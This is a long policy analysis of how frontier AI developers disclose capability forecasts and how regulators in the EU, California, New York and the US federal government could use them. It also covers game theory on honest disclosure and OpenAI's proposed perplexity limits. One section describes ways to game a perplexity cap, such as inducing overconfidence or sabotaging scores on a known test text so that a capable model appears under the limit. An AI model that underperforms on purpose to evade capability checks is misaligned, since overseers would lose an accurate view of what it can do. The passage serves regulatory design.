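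Someone at the AI Office has to read these disclosures and work out what they imply. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter doubted in 2025 that anyone would. In a statement accompanying the final text, they wrote that scanning developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" at the office, because its few staff always faced urgent deadlines. They recommended creating a technical foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.

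Only companies that sign the Code have these duties. The Act doesn't require anyone to estimate timelines to higher tiers. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and Kodama and Chen note that companies in its position may receive more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, although it would lose the presumption of conformity.

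### The AI Act's notice about computation

The AI Act contains a binding forward-looking duty, but it concerns computation rather than capabilities. Under Article 52(1), a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Companies reserve chips and budget for large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training ends, and perhaps before it starts, that a model will meet the threshold.

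This is a forecast about something the company controls, so it should usually be accurate, but it contains very little information about capability. The safety chapter was written on the assumption that the rules for systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but its drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. If hundreds of models trigger the notice, a regulator can't use it to identify which of them might be dangerous.

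The notice may be useful mainly because it starts the timetable for a better forecast. A company new to the rules has four weeks after the notice to finish its framework, then five business days to submit it. The AI Office should have the company's first estimates for higher tiers about five weeks after it learns the model is coming.

Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of the Act's enforcement. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 3% would be just under $2 billion.

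### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. The main reporting duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk and protect their model weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, says the law requires the kind of framework and model documentation that Anthropic and some other companies already published voluntarily.

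None of these documents has to contain a forecast. However, a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to publish probabilities for each capability threshold every six months, the state could presumably enforce that promise. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against making it.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's law has a similar requirement, and the EU Code also covers risks from internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a standard for a single report that would satisfy all three. Under it, a company would write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more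 capable or riskier model internally. This would be much better than waiting for the end of a quarter. On a calendar-quarter schedule, both the public warning about Astra and its release would have fallen between the June and September summaries.

The part of SB 53 most relevant to the 30% and 10% example is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that volunteers a forecast of 10% while planning around 30% might be violating that ban. The state would have to prove what the company believed, and the company could argue that its forecast was about capability, not catastrophic risk. The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption rightly protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but an insincere company could also use it as a defense.

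An employee might supply the proof. Kodama and Chen explain that California forbids retaliation against employees who work on risk and report a violation of SB 53 to the state's attorney general, and that it protects any California-based employee who reports to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Someone who had seen the memo with the 30% estimate could therefore pass it on. Europe has a similar option in the AI Office's online tool for whistleblowers.

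California's penalties are small for the largest companies. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and about eight minutes of revenue for one taking in money at a rate of $65 billion a year. A finding that a developer had misled the public would probably damage it more than the fine, especially if it was about to list on the stock market.

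New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, describe it as quite similar to California's law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster reporting of safety incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A quick report helps the authorities respond to an incident, but they would need a forecast to prepare for one.

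### The federal position

Unlike the states, the federal government has used a voluntary accord and a secret evaluation framework. The White House accord of September 2026 encouraged companies to give evaluators access through which they might come across internal forecasts, but it does not require companies to disclose those forecasts.

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law that would have applied rules much like California's nationwide. It would have required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and document each model when they deploy it, but not to disclose forecasts. Developers would also have faced penalties for lying about whether they follow their frameworks.

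The administration also has an unpublished framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy tried to obtain it through a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit. The government responded in September with 132 pages of records, almost entirely redacted. They showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, argues that secrecy on this subject invites corruption as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent.

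Developers may be giving officials forecasts under this framework, and there are decent reasons to keep some of them confidential. Keeping the criteria secret is harder to defend, because outside forecasters can't estimate when a model will cross an unpublished threshold, and developers can't either unless officials have privately told them what it is.

### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Forecasts | Measurements | Plans | Recipient and timing |
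| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, safety framework | Date of exceeding the highest tier reached so far, as a range or probabilities | Tiers have to be measurable | Safeguards for each tier | AI Office, within five business days of completion |
| EU Code, model report | How future models may differ in capabilities | Test results and sample outputs | Development and new safeguards, with a six-month outlook | AI Office, by release or up to 15 business days later |
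| EU joint forecast (proposed) | Companies' forecasts, anonymised and combined | None | None | Twice a year |
| AI Act, Article 52(1) | That a model will pass 10^25 operations | That a model has passed 10^25 operations | None | Commission, within two weeks |
| SB 53, published documents | None | Risk assessments of new models | How the company will assess and reduce risk | Public, with model reports at release |
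| SB 53, internal use | None | Summaries of risk assessments | None | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | More detailed frameworks than SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| Federal evaluation framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unpublished |

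## What a public explanation of a forecast contains and what it changes

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a forecast with its reasoning, and a developer that wanted to would have no standard format to follow. It could easily end up publishing a warning like OpenAI's from December 2025, which nobody can score.

### The parts of a useful explanation

An explanation should start with a question precise enough that the company and its critics would agree on the answer a year later. Such questions are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of one. A forecast of "Critical cyber capability" is therefore too vague.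 The company has to specify the test, how much human help the test allows and who will judge the result, then give a date and a probability.

The explanation also has to describe the forecast's evidence, method and assumptions about training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before a large training run, companies could share its expected dates, computation, data and resulting capability level. Scaling laws connect these figures, so outsiders can check them against one another. For example, a company that plans to use ten times as much computation as last time but expects no new capabilities would need to explain why.

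Companies will be tempted to omit from the explanation what would change their estimate and how their last forecast turned out. If a company doesn't say in advance what would change its estimate, it can later explain any change however it likes. Readers also can't tell how much to trust the new forecast without knowing the company's record.

The developer in the example, if it were candid, might publish this:

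> As of 1 January 2027, we see a 30% chance that by 31 December we will have a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in at least 5 of 20 well-defended systems and turn each into a working attack. We see an 8% chance that we will have one by 30 June. An outside testing company will choose the systems and judge the results, and a model counts even if only our own staff can use it. We expect our next large training run to finish in the spring. Based on 40 smaller runs, we think it has an 80% chance of reaching its target loss. If it does, we see a 60% chance that the model solves most of our private hacking exercises, and if it solves them, a 60% chance that it passes the test above. The last figure is mostly judgement, and six of our security staff gave answers from 35% to 80%. We assume that we will not postpone or enlarge the run. We will raise our year-end forecast to 36%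 if the run reaches the target loss and lower it to 6% if it misses. We will publish a new figure within two weeks of finding out, and in any case on 1 July. A year ago we gave a 15% chance that a model would pass an easier version of this test during 2026, and one passed in September. We had underestimated the gains from reinforcement learning and now allow for more.

A reader can check that an 80% chance of ending up at 36% and a 20% chance of ending up at 6% average out to 30%. The security staff disagreed enough to affect whether the forecast reaches the regulator's 20% trigger. The lowest of their six answers would make the forecast 18%, and the highest would make it 40%.

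The company would find it harder to disclose 10% in this format. It could lower the 80% figure, but the smaller runs support that figure, and the result will be known by the summer. It would do better to lower the final judgement from 60% to 18%, which brings the total down to 10%. But none of the six staff members gave a figure that low, so the company would have to misreport their views too. A regulator that can ask for only one extra detail should probably ask for the spread of opinion on the step that relies most on judgement.

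### What outsiders can do with it

A confidential filing gets only as much scrutiny as the regulator's staff have time to give it. Within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its perplexity data, outsiders had pointed out problems with its code sample and tokenizer that a small government office might have missed.

Publication also helps people who need to prepare but would never see a filing. Belfield mentions public services such as schools, and outside evaluators, who can plan their work if they know when training will finish. A hospital's security staff would want to know about the forecast above.

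Publishing forecasts makes them easy for outsiders to compare. If three developers answered the same question with 30%, 25% and 3%, journalists would ask the third why its forecast was so much lower. A regulator could compare the forecasts in private, but then the public couldn't ask why officials had read a forecast of 30% and done nothing.

The federal government hasn't published its framework for testing models, so if companies are giving officials forecasts under it, outsiders have no way to tell whether the officials use them well. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release, Gold reports (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still couldn't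 say which models the framework covered or who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### One statement, two audiences

A public forecast reaches investors and regulators together, which can change whether the developer tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when speaking to both audiences at once encourages or discourages honesty. Their model has two possible states of the world, a speaker who knows which is true, and two listeners who each choose between two actions.

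A developer's state is "near" if its next model will probably cross the threshold soon and "far" if it probably won't. Investors decide whether to pay a high price for the developer's shares, and the regulator decides whether to start work on safeguards. Let v be how much better off the developer is when investors believe the truth about its state than when they believe the opposite, and let w be the same difference for the regulator's beliefs. The developer is tempted to lie to investors if v is negative and to the regulator if w is negative.

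If the developer speaks to investors alone, they can believe it only if v is at least zero in both states. If it speaks to the regulator alone, the same goes for w. In public it has to tell both the same thing, so only the totals count:

v(near) + w(near) ≥ 0 and v(far) + w(far) ≥ 0

The table applies these conditions to four invented developers. Each sum gives v first, then w.

| Developer | Near | Far | Credible to regulator in private? | Credible in public? |
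| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: investors soon punish hype | 8 − 5 = 3 | −3 + 5 = 2 | No | Yes |
| B: investors reward hype as much as truth | 8 − 5 = 3 | −8 + 5 = −3 | No | No |
| C: candid with the regulator, about to list its shares | 4 + 2 = 6 | −4 + 1 = −3 | Yes | No |
| D: like C, but with little to gain from investors | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

In private, Developer A would always tell investors "near" and the regulator "far", whatever its actual forecast. In public, either lie would hurt the developer more with one audience than it would help with the other, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

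Opposite temptations don't by themselves make a developer honest. Developer B earns as much from investors with a false claim of "near" as with a true one, so it always says "near" and nobody learns anything from its forecast. Developer A is honest because a false claim of "near" earns it less than a true one, perhaps because its share price falls when the model disappoints. A detailed explanation should help because investors who can examine the evidence are harder to fool.

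Developer C should worry supporters of publication. It would be candid with the regulator in private, perhaps because it wants help protecting a dangerous model but doesn't want needless rules for a harmless one. But the coming share sale gives it a strong reason to say "near" in public even when the truth is "far", so its public forecast is uninformative. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. After the share sale, the company may be more like developer D, whose public statements are credible.

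Rivals also hear public claims. One of Farrell and Gibbons's examples is a company whose claims reach both investors and a rival considering entering its business. The company would say anything to keep the rival out. If raising money matters more to the company, its public claims stay honest because investors hear them, and the rival learns from them too. If keeping the rival out matters more, investors can't believe the public claims either.

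Even a developer that would be honest in public may prefer to say nothing. If investors already expect A's next model to be powerful and the regulator assumes it won't be, A gets 8 by staying silent instead of 3 when the truth is "near", and 5 instead of 2 when the truth is "far". That may be part of why developers publish so few probabilities, and it is an argument for making public forecasts compulsory.

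How far the model applies to real forecasts is uncertain. If there are only two possible states, a speaker who would be candid with each audience separately can also be candid with both in public. But McLean (2008) added a third state in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* and found cases where a speaker who can share information credibly in private can't say anything credible in public. Probabilities can take many values, so McLean's result may be more relevant. The basic idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence in a laboratory that adding a second audience changes communication with the first.

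### What publication costs the developer

Belfield acknowledges that disclosing training dates and computation would give competitors clues about a company's release dates, costs and performance, and that competitors might change their plans in response. Charnock and colleagues see a risk for everyone else as well, because competitors might feel compelled to speed up their internal research if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing to its own. A public forecast of 30% could have the same effect.

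The sample explanation reveals fairly little to rivals. It gives a season rather than a date for the end of training, and it omits the target loss and the size of the run. A rival would learn that the company expects a strong model in the spring, but would probably have guessed that already.

It is harder to judge how much companies should disclose about security. Details of a company's defences could help attackers, so Belfield would have companies state publicly only whether their security meets their commitments, and give the details to governments. He is less concerned about disclosing the location of the largest computing clusters, which are becoming too big to hide. Thieves could use the forecast itself to learn roughly when there will be something worth stealing. But the government's cyber agencies would learn this too, and they can help protect a training run only if they know about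 it.

Belfield thinks the paperwork would be a small burden because companies already have the information. That is surely true of dates and computation, but a company may never have estimated its chance of passing a particular test, and doing so properly would take some of its best researchers away from other work.

### The safe harbour for forward-looking statements

Company lawyers will probably worry most about being sued. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, companies already face lawsuits over allegedly incomplete disclosures about AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also begun to scrutinise companies that misrepresent their use of AI.

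An honest probability is fairly easy to defend, but a detailed explanation gives an unhappy investor more evidence to use against the company. If the company forecast 30% and the model failed the test, the investor's lawyer would cite any staff member whose estimate appeared in the explanation as 35%.

American law already protects some predictions. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements" in *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code. It shields a company from private lawsuits under the Securities Exchange Act if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ from the prediction. Even without that label and those warnings, the company is protected if the investor who sues can't prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement knowing it was false or misleading.

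Either protection is enough, so a company that discloses 10% while planning around 30% could still rely on its cautions, even if a memo with the higher figure proved that an executive knew the disclosure was misleading. The congressional report on the law, as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, told courts to look only at the cautions and not at the speaker's state of mind. Taken literally, that would protect a liar who chose the right cautions. In 2004, a federal appeals court made such cases harder to dismiss early, because the cautions might have left out the main risks the company knew about. A warning that omits the staff's own 30% estimate could well have that flaw.

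For AI developers the safe harbour has several gaps:

- It covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC, so a privately held developer gets nothing from it.
- It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Companies have strong reasons to exaggerate at that point, so the exclusion is sensible, but it also gives an honest company a reason to stop publishing forecasts for months.
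- Its definition covers financial projections, management's plans for products, and the assumptions behind them. A 30% chance that a model can break into well-defended systems doesn't clearly fit any of these.
- It doesn't stop lawsuits by the SEC, or action by California under SB 53.

The law also imposes no duty to update a forecast that has gone out of date.

Cautions tend to become boilerplate. A company might lose its protection if it leaves out a risk but loses nothing by adding one, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Once a court has accepted some wording, other companies have good reason to copy it. The result is a sentence such as "actual capabilities may differ materially because of competition, regulation, chip supply and other factors", which would be true of any model. A caution such as "If the run misses its target loss, our forecast will fall to 6%" is much more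 useful because it specifies one event and its effect on the forecast.

Legal protection alone may not produce better forecasts. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* reports that in 1997, after the first year of a law protecting companies' forward-looking statements from some lawsuits, the SEC found that companies hadn't used it to improve the quality or amount of those disclosures. Possible explanations were that courts had not yet shown how they would apply the law and that companies still feared suits under state law. The law's first year is limited evidence, but AI developers would face both problems under any new protection.

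The SEC could close some of the gaps without a new act of Congress. The law lets it add types of statement to the definition, create further exemptions and lift the exclusion for initial public offerings. For example, it could protect capability forecasts only if they include a probability, a record of past forecasts and a promise to update. The SEC is already revising its rules on share sales. In *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg (2026) think its May 2026 proposal could be the most significant reform of those rules in over 20 years.

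### Who should see what, and how soon

Most proposals give the government more information than the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report upcoming training runs to the government alone. Evidence of risks and dangerous capabilities would go to the government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information themselves. A capability forecast fits both categories, because it describes both a dangerous capability and an upcoming run. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap.

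Charnock and colleagues prefer that developers give regulators full reports and give the public redacted or high-level summaries. Developers could publish sensitive facts, such as how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, after a short delay. They would report benchmark scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. This schedule would suit forecasts better than one tied to product releases. A forecast published at a model's release comes too late, and a company rushing to launch is unlikely to write its explanation carefully.

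Redaction works well for evidence but badly for the probability. If the public version gives 10% and the confidential version gives 30%, the public is worse off than with no forecast. A company that is about to sell shares, like developer C, has the best case for keeping its probability confidential for a while, but people would then be buying its shares without knowing something the regulator already knew.

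A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, drew attention in Washington in October 2026. It would give the government a closer look at how companies use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

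ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI governance, proposes that developers file confidential reports every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people review. Only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight would need a public summary, but the government would publish a combined report each year.

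These are measurements. ARI deliberately bases its standards on what models can already do rather than on "hypothetical or supposed capabilities", so a filing under its plan wouldn't contain the 30% forecast. The filing would still help a regulator judge such a forecast, because automated research could plausibly speed up progress beyond its past trend.

ARI also promises that no developer will face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. That removes one reason to understate forecasts but leaves the ratchet effect in place. The government would use what it learns from the filings when it sets the next round of standards, and under ARI's plan standards can rise but never fall below a level already set. A candid company could therefore still face permanently stricter rules.

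Others want more of this made public. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated research. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, would put AI disclosures into SEC filings and extend public reporting to large private companies, which would probably also bring them inside the safe harbour. But they would base the disclosures on material impacts instead of abstract capabilities, so a hacking forecast would appear only if it mattered to investors. A September 2026 Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

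| Proposal | What the government gets | What the public gets | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolt and colleagues | Upcoming training runs, risks and safeguards | Nothing directly, though independent experts see risks and safeguards | Includes runs that have not started |
| Belfield | Full plans, security measures and expected capabilities | Whatever is not too risky or commercially sensitive | Before training |
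| Charnock and colleagues | Full reports on internal models | Redacted or high-level summaries, some of them delayed | Benchmark scores at least every 90 days |
| ARI | Measures of automated research | Summaries on safety and oversight, and a combined annual report | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change |
| Strauss and colleagues | SEC filings | The same filings | With the company's SEC reports |

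How long a company can delay the public version depends on the regulator's lead time. In the example, the model crosses the threshold in month eight and safeguards take six months, so the regulator has to start by the end of month two. Suppose the company files 10% because of an honest mistake in its curve fitting, which outside experts would find within two weeks of publication. If the public version comes out after one month, the regulator can still be ready two weeks before the model crosses the threshold. If it comes out after three months, the regulator will be six weeks late. The company could safely withhold the size of its training run for three months, but it needs to publish the question, the probability and the method much sooner.

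## How a regulator turns forecasts into thresholds

A developer's forecast, read with its explanation, can help a regulator decide where to set a threshold, when a duty should start, which developer to examine first and when to revise an old threshold.

A threshold should sit far enough below the dangerous level of ability that safeguards can be ready before a model reaches that level. How far depends on the expected pace of progress. Suppose a regulator thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can do hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. The regulator needs six months to prepare, and the length of tasks models can do is forecast to double every five months. Six months is 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3, so the threshold should be at about 17 hours. If the forecast doubling time were three months, the threshold should be at 10 hours.

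A regulator with one team of testers needs only the order of the developers' forecasts to decide whom to examine first. If every developer disclosed half its true figure, the order would stay the same. But a developer that understates its forecast more than its rivals do can be examined later than it should be. The regulator should therefore choose some inspections at random, and examine early any developer whose forecast is far below what outsiders expect of it.

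Regulators need to revise old thresholds because the same resources produce more capable models each year. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall and better methods for the rest, so the number of operations needed falls more slowly than the cost. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining used in two well-known models, and doubts that caps on computation alone would slow such discoveries much. A regulator with a forecast of how fast methods will improve can schedule a revision before a small, efficient model becomes capable enough to need oversight while still falling under the threshold.

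### When to act on a forecast

When a duty takes effect depends on the loss from acting needlessly, F, and the loss from acting too late, M. Let p be the chance that the model crosses the threshold within the lead time.

- If the regulator acts now, it wastes F when the model doesn't cross. The expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If it waits, it suffers M when the model does cross. The expected cost is p × M.

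It should act when waiting costs more, so when p × M > (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, that is:

p > F / (F + M)

The trigger depends only on the ratio of M to F. If acting too late is five times as bad as acting needlessly, we can set F to 1 and M to 5, which puts the trigger at 1/6, or about 17%. (The 20% trigger in the earlier examples corresponds to an M of 4.) At the imaginary developer's true forecast of 30%, waiting has an expected loss of 1.5 and acting 0.7, so the duty should start. At its disclosed forecast of 10%, waiting appears to have an expected loss of 0.5 and acting 0.9, so the regulator waits. The understatement has more than doubled the true expected loss, from 0.7 to 1.5.

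The forecast has to cover the time until safeguards would be ready if the regulator decided to wait. This regulator needs six months to put safeguards in place. If it reviews forecasts twice a year, waiting until the next review means safeguards won't be ready for 12 months, so its effective lead time is 12 months. A regulator that could decide again every week would need a forecast covering only slightly more than six months (the six-month chance was 8% in the sample explanation above). It could wait a few weeks for more results from the training run.

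The rule also assumes that acting now prevents the whole of M. In the sample explanation, 8 of the 30 percentage points are for a crossing in the first six months, too soon for safeguards begun today to help. Counting only the other 22 points, acting now saves 0.22 × 5 = 1.1 and wastes 0.7, so it is still worthwhile.

Regulators can also take cheaper steps than imposing a full set of safeguards. The table applies the rule to four steps with invented costs, assuming that taking any of them too late would cost the same 5.

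| Step | Cost if needless (F) | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the evidence behind the forecast | 0.05 | 1% |
| Book outside testers | 0.25 | 5% |
| Require safeguards | 1 | 17% |
| Stop the training run | 5 | 50% |

This ladder of thresholds also helps with a problem that any published trigger creates, which is that developers know what number to stay under. If a developer whose real forecast is 30% discloses 10%, the regulator still asks for the evidence and books testers, and either step might uncover the real forecast. To avoid both steps, the developer would have to disclose less than 1%, which would be very hard to defend.

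The hard part is agreeing on M. Someone who thinks lateness is 50 times as bad as needless action would require safeguards at 2%, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad would wait for 50%, even if both accept the same forecast. A regulator should probably publish its F and M so that people can argue about them separately from the forecast.

### Adjusting a forecast the regulator doesn't trust

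If a company discloses a 10% forecast but the real figure might be 30%, the regulator's simplest option is to discount the report. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the 10% is sincere and a 40% chance that it hides a 30%, its own estimate should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, just above the trigger. The estimate exceeds the trigger whenever the regulator thinks the chance of a hidden 30% is greater than one in three, so it can act without first catching the company lying.

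Discounting is unfair to a developer that honestly forecasts 10%, because the regulator treats it the same as one that shades its forecast. Developers will also learn to expect the discount and may shade their forecasts further to offset it, as in the cheap-talk model, so a fixed discount is likely to stop working after a while.

A regulator can instead add the same margin to everyone's forecast. One way is to double the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. That turns 10% into 18% and 30% into 46%, and never gives a figure above 100%. But a margin makes sense only if forecasts tend to be too low. The formula F / (F + M) already accounts for late action being worse than needless action, so a regulator that adds a margin just to be careful accounts for that twice. Past underestimates provide some justification for a margin, but the record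 is much too short to show whether doubling the odds is the right correction.

A regulator could also start with a strict default and relax it when a developer provides good evidence. It might assume a 30% chance for every frontier developer, and lower that figure for one that lets an auditor confirm that its next run is small or that its early results are poor. A developer then gains nothing by keeping quiet. The EU's AI Act already works like this for computation, because the developer of a model above its threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. But a developer can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so some harmless models would stay under the strict rule.

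Finally, the regulator can pool forecasts. Say the developer discloses 10%, an outside panel gives 25% and the regulator's own extension of past trends gives 20%. The average is 18% and the median is 20%, and either is high enough to start the duty. If the developer had honestly disclosed 30%, the average would have been 25%, so understating its forecast by 20 points lowered the average by only 7. But if the regulator gave the developer half the total weight because of its inside information, the pooled figure would be 16% and the duty wouldn't start. Developers' advantage from inside information seems to be greatest over a few months and then fade, so a regulator could reasonably give them more weight on the six-month question than on the 12-month one.

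A regulator can also check a company's forecast against rivals' forecasts about their own models. If two similar companies put their chances at 30% and 35%, a third company's 10% looks odd, and the regulator could move it halfway towards the others' average, to about 21%. To do this, the regulator must know which company made each forecast, and the anonymous joint forecast discussed under the EU Code would hide that.

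### OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity

Of several proposals to hold back development at some level of capability, OpenAI's comes closest to turning a forecast into a threshold. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggests that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow.

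A limit on loss gives much more warning than a limit on hacking ability. Developers can forecast loss before a large run begins, watch it fall during training and stop the run at the limit, whereas testers can't measure hacking ability until a model is good enough to test.

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

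Outside reactions were fairly positive. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as calling perplexity a natural metric for limits under many possible schemes. Another METR employee, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but preferred it to computation, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Anthropic prefers tests of capability. Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that the company hadn't named a concrete alternative, and urged it to publish its own perplexity figures. Anthropic has since published its loss curve.

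### The disagreement over units

Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures aren't in the same units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word, which lowers their average loss per token. Without adjusting for this, Anthropic would look much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard.

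Adjusting for how models split text into tokens seems right. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a simple version, which divides a model's total loss on a text by a common number of tokens. In an invented example, one company's model splits a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and another's splits it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.62. The second model appears to have gone well past a limit of 0.68. But the total losses are 988 and 992, so the models predict the text about equally well. Divided by 1,300 tokens, the second model's loss is also about 0.76.

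Besides tokens, the developers would have to agree on a test text that none of the models had seen in training. They would also have to agree on an input length, because *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) finds that the length of the test passages biases the score. None of this is especially difficult for engineers, but rivals could take months to negotiate it, since each would know which choice of text made its own model look weaker. The delay matters because, at the recent pace of OpenAI's loss curve, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in only about five months.

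### How developers could get round a perplexity limit

Companies usually try to make their models score well on tests, but under a limit they would want an equally good model to score worse. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some of the text, but it could be extremely capable.

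More subtly, a developer could raise a model's loss by making it overconfident, without changing which word it ranks first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models each choose between two possible next words. One picks the right word 90% of the time and is always 99.9% sure. The other picks it 85% of the time and is always 85% sure. The first model is more accurate, but its loss is 0.69 and the other's is 0.42, because confident mistakes raise the loss so much. A tester could correct for this by rescaling the model's confidence, but would first have to suspect that the developer had made it overconfident.

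Davidmanheim accepts that a developer could easily sabotage a model's performance on a known text, but thinks that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most other measures. That seems plausible if the tester keeps the text secret. Requiring the developer to disclose its predicted loss, and the small training runs it is based on, before a large run begins would also help, because a model that came out far worse than predicted would need an explanation.

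Developers could also obey the limit and keep improving their models after pretraining. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, with a range from about a third to three quarters of the current speed, if his results for open models carry over to the leading companies. He is least sure of that once a cap leaves developers with only other methods of making progress. He adds that half speed might be the right amount of slowdown. Holding capability at a fixed level, however, would require a limit on something else as well.

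Stein-Perlman objects more fundamentally to limiting models at all while research continues. A company at the limit would keep discovering better methods, so model capabilities could jump when the limit was lifted or someone stole those methods. He would rather cap computation or make companies wait before they use new models.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the proposal, summarises its five principles:

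- Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers test the models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- A significantly more capable model has to wait before its developer can use it to improve the next one.
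- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security haven't improved to match.

Two of these, the risk assessment at the start of training and the threshold that blocks training, require forecasts of what the model will be able to do, because it doesn't exist yet. Blocking training goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, in which Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Officials can test a trained model before deciding whether to block its deployment.

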